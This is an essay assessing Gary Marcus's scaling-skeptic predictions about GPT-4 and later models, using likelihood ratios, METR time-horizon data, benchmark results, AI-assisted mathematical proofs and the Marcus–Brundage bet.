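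Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-4 had a 0.99 chance of still hallucinating if scaling skepticism is right and a 0.90 chance if the scaling hypothesis is right. The ratio is 0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1, so someone who began with even odds should now put skepticism at 52 percent. Marcus's correct prediction would then be only weak evidence for his view. If GPT-4 had stopped hallucinating, the ratio would have been 0.01 / 0.10 = 0.1, and skepticism would have fallen much further, to 9 percent.

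The table compares it with two riskier predictions from his list. All the probabilities are made up to show how the method works.

| Prediction | Chance if skepticism is right | Chance if the scaling hypothesis is right | Likelihood ratio if it comes true | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 still hallucinates | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.1 | 52% |
| Developers can't reliably connect its output to other software | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 60% |
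| Within a decade, AI's focus moves from pure scaling to combining methods | 0.80 | 0.30 | 2.7 | 73% |

Marcus's first six predictions were safe ones, and they overlap, so together they add less evidence than six independent predictions would. A model that hallucinates will also make stupid errors and give some bad medical advice, so several of them are partly the same prediction. Even if all six were independent, with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 each, the ratios would multiply to only about 1.8 and raise confidence in the skeptical view from 50 to 64 percent.

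The prediction that GPT-4 would lose to Cicero at Diplomacy was precise but safe, because believers in scaling would have expected the same result. The software prediction was riskier, and it has held up worst of the forecasts about GPT-4. The last prediction in the table best distinguishes the theories, but it wasn't about GPT-4.

Marcus made more informative forecasts in his June 2022 exchange with Alexander. He put the chance that AI needs a paradigm shift at 90 percent, compared with Alexander's 60, and the chance that it will need symbol manipulation at 80 percent, compared with 34. Alexander summarized both sets of odds in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 228*. Marcus also promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if a "GPT-10" that was merely a bigger GPT-3 could watch whole movies and answer subtle questions about the characters' motives. The December list, which he later reissued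 for GPT-5, included no probabilities.

### What the other scorecards grade

Marcus briefly graded the seven predictions himself. The 15 prompts test examples he had published in 2020, and the bet with Vitor was about images. People sometimes also treat three other scorecards as verdicts on his record, but each measures something else.

Oliver Habryka, who heads the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, graded seven predictions Marcus had made for 2024. Marcus had claimed seven out of seven and asked Habryka for a critique. Habryka compared each prediction with its opposite and judged which looked more correct in hindsight. For example, Marcus had predicted "modest lasting corporate adoption", but Habryka thought the opposite, very low or very rapid adoption, was clearly closer to the truth. He gave Marcus full marks for predicting price wars and no robust solution to hallucinations, and 3.25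 out of seven overall.

Marcus called this "incredibly uncharitable". He was especially annoyed that Habryka had marked false his prediction of no massive advance, "no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5", because OpenAI had developed its reasoning models that year. Marcus replied that practically everyone had expected GPT-5 soon. There is some support for this, since in January 2024 the probability on a prediction market was 76 percent that it would arrive before 2025. Marcus deserves credit for the GPT-5 part, but he had also predicted no massive advance under any other name.

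The GPT-4 list does better under Habryka's method, which inverts each prediction and compares the two versions. The inverted predictions would be that GPT-4 is easy to control, reasons reliably, rarely hallucinates, connects smoothly to other software, is an AGI and has solved alignment. At GPT-4's release, Marcus's version was closer to the truth in all six cases. But the list was safe, because hardly any serious researcher would have defended "GPT-4 will solve alignment" in December 2022. Inverting a prediction tests whether it came true, and a grader also has to ask who believed the opposite to learn whether it was informative.

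Stephen McAleese took a riskier approach in February 2023, a month before GPT-4's release. He estimated how much computing power OpenAI would use and applied scaling laws to get the model's text-prediction loss. He then forecast its score on the MMLU benchmark from the relation between loss and test scores in older models. He predicted 79.4 percent, above the existing record of 75.2, and GPT-4 scored 86.4.

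McAleese called his prediction of GPT-4's score fairly accurate because it was off by only 8.1 percent of the true score. A commenter objected that McAleese had predicted 20.6 percent wrong answers and the actual figure was 13.6, so he expected about 50 percent more errors than GPT-4 made. The commenter's measure is better near the top of a scale, where a gain of a few points can eliminate a large share of the remaining errors. McAleese also wrongly expected GPT-4 to accept only text, and he underestimated its computing power by a factor of about four, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI.

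McAleese's forecast was less accurate than Marcus's list but more useful, because he gave a number. Readers could see that GPT-4 had exceeded the trend he extrapolated and ask why. That result is weak evidence about whether Marcus was right, though, since his predictions were mostly about reliability.

*Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt, 2026) is the largest scorecard, with 2,218 testable claims from Marcus's whole newsletter, 474 posts beginning in May 2022. Claude and ChatGPT scored the claims in separate runs against the evidence as of 2 March 2026, and davegoldblatt then reconciled the results. Marcus was right more often than wrong on the claims that could be checked, and he did best on specific, technical ones.

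In an online discussion carried by frontpage, Goldblatt added that the evidence supported 57 percent of 120 claims about hallucinations and contradicted 41 percent of 63 claims about an AI bubble. He thought the evidence most strongly contradicted the claims that deep learning was hitting a wall, which Marcus made more often as contradictions accumulated. If Goldblatt is right, Marcus has been better at identifying what is wrong with current models than at predicting where the field is going.

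These figures need a lot of caution because no human checked the verdicts, and Claude stored them without its reasons or sources, so nobody can audit a particular one. Goldblatt acknowledged this and called the dataset closer to a first draft than a final verdict. Some of the supported claims are also trivial, such as that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand. A commenter suggested linking claims into chains, so that a true claim would earn less credit when Marcus used it to support a false one. That would test his theory much better, and it would require human judgment.

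### What people expected in 2022

Many people expected GPT-4 to be far better than it was, which gives Marcus a good reply to the charge that his predictions were empty. He said he wrote the list in response to the "tremendous optimism" he had heard from much of the AI community. In Fortune (2025), he recalled that the field was "absolutely furious" when he questioned scaling in March 2022. He also recalled that Sam Altman wrote "AGI is going to be wild" less than an hour after DALL-E's release, and ridiculed Marcus for doubting that deep learning would lead to AGI.

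Most of this is Marcus's own account, which conflates two disputes. People were angry with him for doubting that scaling would eventually produce AGI, but that doesn't mean they expected the next model to stop making things up. Even Altman warned before the release that people would be disappointed. Alexander, who was optimistic about scaling, gave only a 66 percent chance that some language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning by 2030.

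Still, some people did expect an AGI, as Altman complained, and the predictions were informative for them. Suppose one of them had given GPT-4 only a 0.50 chance of still hallucinating. The likelihood ratio against that person's view is then 0.99 / 0.50, or about 2, which is a real reason to expect less of GPT-4. But that person could still believe, as Alexander did, that a much larger model might succeed.

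## What later models show about scaling skepticism

The models released since GPT-4 are a much better test of Alexander's and Marcus's views than GPT-4 was. Both sides agree that these models are far more capable, but they disagree about whether the remaining errors come from a permanent defect, whether scaling produced the gains, and how close the models are to AGI.

### A fixed defect or a shrinking error rate

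METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compares models by their time horizon, a measure it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It hires skilled professionals to do tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, of roughly this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

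Here t is the time a task takes a human, and b sets how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

Epoch AI's *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)*, a page of benchmark results, lists a time horizon of 5 minutes 22 seconds for GPT-4. The longest on the page is 17 hours 25 minutes, nearly 200 times as long. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer by searching the web, GPT-4 scored 36 percent and the best model scored 97 percent. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because the top scores are so close to the maximum (*GPQA Diamond*, 2026).

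The 200-fold gain calls for some caution because METR warns that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are about equally hard for models, so the early gains by GPT-4's successors were easier than they look. But later models continued to improve. METR added much longer tasks in November 2026, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

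In late 2024, Marcus still argued in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* that newer models got his old examples right without robustly solving the general problems behind them. A 50 percent success rate is also far from reliable. If b were 1 for both models, a 99 percent chance of success would require a task 99 times shorter than the time horizon, or about three seconds for GPT-4 and eleven minutes for the best model. Marcus could object that eleven minutes is still short, though a believer in scaling could answer that it is about 200 times as long as GPT-4 managed.

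METR doesn't publish a 99 percent time horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. It expects the 99 percent trend to be similar to the 50 and 80 percent trends, since those horizons have risen similarly. Readers discussing *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, noticed that the two horizons had begun to diverge.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency directly, using 544 questions that people find easy. The Google researchers wrote the questions in families of four close variants and asked each one several times. The five best of 18 models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, and in every family they could find the right answer at least once. When the researchers required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, those models averaged 85.8 percent. The best of them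 reached 92.4 percent. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identified it as GPT-6.2 Astra.

Part of this gap is arithmetic. If a model is right 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right only 89 percent of the time (0.97^4). The researchers also kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it, so the scores understate how reliable models are on ordinary easy questions. The best models could solve every family at least once, so they seem to lack consistency more than ability. That fits a shrinking error rate better than a fixed defect, though a user still can't tell which answer is wrong.

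Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, though, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word. Several models failed it, three years after Marcus mocked GPT-4's trouble with "third". *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also revealed consistent weaknesses.

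Text questions that people find easy but the best models get wrong are getting hard to find. The SimpleBench Team wrote more than 200 trick questions about everyday situations, on which nine people averaged 83.7 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable has scored 81.9 percent, and the team has crossed out its claim that humans still do better.

Marcus complained mainly about hallucinations, or made-up facts, which are only one kind of wrong answer. Two of the ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, require a model to write biographies and legal briefs without inventing anything. In September 2026 Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. This is one skeptic's impression, not a measurement, but it covers long factual writing, where a single invented fact does damage.

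So far, the evidence suggests that error rates are falling, at least for text. Visual perception is the best candidate for a more persistent weakness, but miscounting coffee mugs in a photograph is different from being unable to build a world model, the failing Marcus diagnosed in 2022. Researchers could settle the question by writing new questions of the same kinds every year, keeping them secret, and requiring consistent answers. If errors fell in every category with each generation, it would be hard to maintain that the models have a fixed defect, but if one category stopped improving while the rest continued, that would support Marcus's claim of a general class of error.

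### What developers added after GPT-4

OpenAI trained GPT-4 to predict text and then adjusted it using people's ratings. Its successors also learn by reinforcement learning on checkable problems. A model attempts a problem many times, such as writing a program that must pass certain tests. Software checks each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind of text that led to a correct answer. This method rewards correct answers rather than likely sentences. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it has driven the gains in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply where success is hard to define or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new direction for research.

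This training also made it worthwhile for models to reason at length before answering. They write out a solution step by step and can detect a mistake and try another approach. Developers can therefore improve the answers by using more computing power per question, without enlarging the network.

Developers also gave models tools, including the ability to run code. In *Math is hard* (2023), Marcus discussed a model that researchers had trained on 50 million records of arithmetic and that still got many multiplications wrong. He pointed out that 47323 × 19223 is always 909690029, and a close answer is still wrong. A model that can run code writes the multiplication as one line of a program, and ordinary software gives the user the exact product. That doesn't show that the network understands multiplication.

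In mathematics, models also use proof checkers. The best known is Lean, which checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A model can propose a proof, get back the step that Lean rejects, and try again. Lean is a hand-built symbolic system, so a language model working with it is neurosymbolic by almost any definition.

None of this is pure scaling, which is what Marcus was arguing against. OpenAI itself seems to have come to expect less from enlarging the original text training. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far* argues that GPT-5 probably wasn't built on a much better text-trained model, which suggests OpenAI found reinforcement learning a better use of its money. This is an outsider's inference, since OpenAI hasn't disclosed the details.

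Believers in scaling can fairly reply that developers scaled the new methods too. *METR time horizons now 10x year* found that time horizons had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It linked the faster pace to rising spending on reinforcement learning and expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once that spending became a large share of the total. The slowdown hadn't come by November 2026. Faisal reported a doubling every 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold a year. If the gains depend on how much computing power goes into the new training, the general lesson that more computing power brings more ability still holds, even though the training methods changed.

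Prediction 7 makes several claims, and they deserve different grades.

| Part of prediction 7 | Evidence by December 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Within a decade, AI's focus moves from scaling language models to combining them with other techniques | Developers combine them with reasoning training, tools and proof checkers, but keep scaling as well | Mostly true, about six years early |
| Scaling alone is useful "only to a point" | Developers added other methods before anyone had established where pure scaling would stop | Plausible but untested |
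| Trustworthy general intelligence will come from more structured systems with more built-in knowledge | No system exists that both sides accept as AGI | Undecided |
| Historians in 2043 see an early overemphasis on language models | None yet | Too early |

The top row is Marcus's best result on the list, because many believers in scaling would have bet against it in 2022. But he expected developers to build in more knowledge and structure, whereas much of the progress came from training the same general kind of network in a new way.

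The argument over what counts as neurosymbolic sharpened when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. ARC Prize, which tests AI systems, ran Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments. Astra did better than humans on 96 percent of the levels. While it played, it wrote compact notes in its own notation, recording the current level, the positions and lengths of moving parts, and what each control did. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus wrote that after campaigning for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, he found this "*extraordinarily* vindicating".

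Connectionists, who explain the mind in terms of neural networks and whom Marcus has criticized for decades, could also cite Astra as evidence for their view. A person who does long multiplication on paper relies on external symbols, but that doesn't show that the brain contains a symbolic program. If Astra's network learned to use its notes in the same way, its success supports the connectionists.

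A harsher charge would be that Marcus waits for someone else's method to work and then relabels it as his own. That is unfair in the case of Lean, because he called for explicit reasoning tools years before language models used proof checkers so effectively. The charge is stronger in the case of Astra, because all text consists of symbols and language models have always produced text. If writing useful notes makes a system neurosymbolic, the term excludes very little.

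Astra also creates a problem for Marcus's theory. In 2022 he thought that world models would require "genuinely new architectures". If Astra is the same general type of network as GPT-4, then such networks can build world models, and Marcus was right about the value of symbols but wrong about what networks can learn to do with them. He could reply that he meant internal models, and that Astra keeps its model in written notes. That reply would preserve his 2022 claim, but Astra would then vindicate him much less.

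OpenAI could largely settle this by disclosing how Astra works. The most important detail is whether engineers built a symbolic component into it or the notation emerged in an ordinary network during training. Marcus complained in the same post that outsiders don't know much about how the system works, and he called the robustness of its world models the key question. ARC Prize's results show that a good deal depends on what surrounds the network, since Astra scored 63 percent on the test in one setup and 99 percent with different software connecting it to the environments.

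### How near AGI is

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a large collection of new mathematical results from an unreleased model. Marcus responded the next day in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*. He wrote that the system could be a legitimate step toward AGI or merely a clever use of Lean and artificial training data, with no value outside mathematics. He thought nobody could tell which it was, because OpenAI hadn't revealed the architecture, the failure rate, or whether the model and Lean had gone back and forth over each proof.

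Six weeks later the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous problem in mathematics, which dates from 1859. It implies that the number of primes up to any number n never differs from a simple estimate by much more than the square root of n. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean code, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). His title is a joke at the expense of skeptics who dismiss language models as "stochastic parrots".

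Marcus called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026), but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and Marcus doubted that current AI could have done it alone. The work relied on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had already translated into Lean, and medicine and business have nothing like it. Marcus compared the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which astonished people but didn't lead to much else.

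The comparison with Deep Blue is weak because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general model that people also use to write software and answer questions. Marcus's point about checkable work is much stronger, and he says he predicted in 2024 that methods relying on such work would help mathematics more than other fields. METR's latest tests support him. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested models on skills that matter for AI research, including judgment. They asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reported. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch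 expects of its employees.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks AI may be much closer to surpassing people than these results suggest. She argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that AI doesn't need to be good at everything if it is good at speeding up AI research. Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is AI capabilities improving twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Cotra believes Anthropic has already crossed it. She calculates that if each round of faster progress produces models that speed up the next, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

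Cotra's evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and outsiders can't check much of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Cotra hadn't read the unredacted version either. Her extrapolation also assumes that poor judgment won't slow the research down, which Marcus would dispute. But by the end of 2027 it should be obvious whether anything like what she predicts has happened.

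Marcus made a bet with Brundage on 30 December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, as decided by a panel of judges. Four are tasks for ordinary adults, such as following the plot of a new film or quickly mastering a new video game. Two, writing legal briefs and producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, need an expert. The other four are to write Pulitzer-caliber books, write Oscar-caliber screenplays, make Nobel-caliber discoveries, and translate mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. A separate system for each task wouldn't count, though some tailoring to each task is allowed.

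Brundage gives $20,000 to charity if he loses, and Marcus gives $2,000 if he does, so Brundage needed to be more than 91 percent sure of winning for the bet to favor him. Forecasters initially favored Marcus, giving him an 83 percent chance in January 2025 on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

The bet is still open. On 3 September 2026, before the autumn's mathematical results, Marcus wrote that he knew of no successes, but some tasks now look close to being completed. Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that it could master many new games. The proof-translation task looks closer, since models now write enormous proofs in Lean, but the terms require success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. After the mathematician Daniel Litt criticized the original wording, Marcus and Brundage limited this task to proofs that rest mostly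 on mathematics already in the libraries. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reported in August 2026 that Litt had since lost his own bet against AI. He conceded that it could write a paper worthy of a prestigious mathematics journal.

For Brundage to win, AI can fail at most two tasks, so even if it does the six easier ones and the proofs, it must also produce a prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery. The terms allow "little or no human involvement" in these three, which would probably rule out a collaboration like Alpöge's. Few people could do any of them, so a win for Brundage would be strong evidence of general intelligence, as both men agreed in advance. Marcus could win even if AI were better than most people at most of the tasks.
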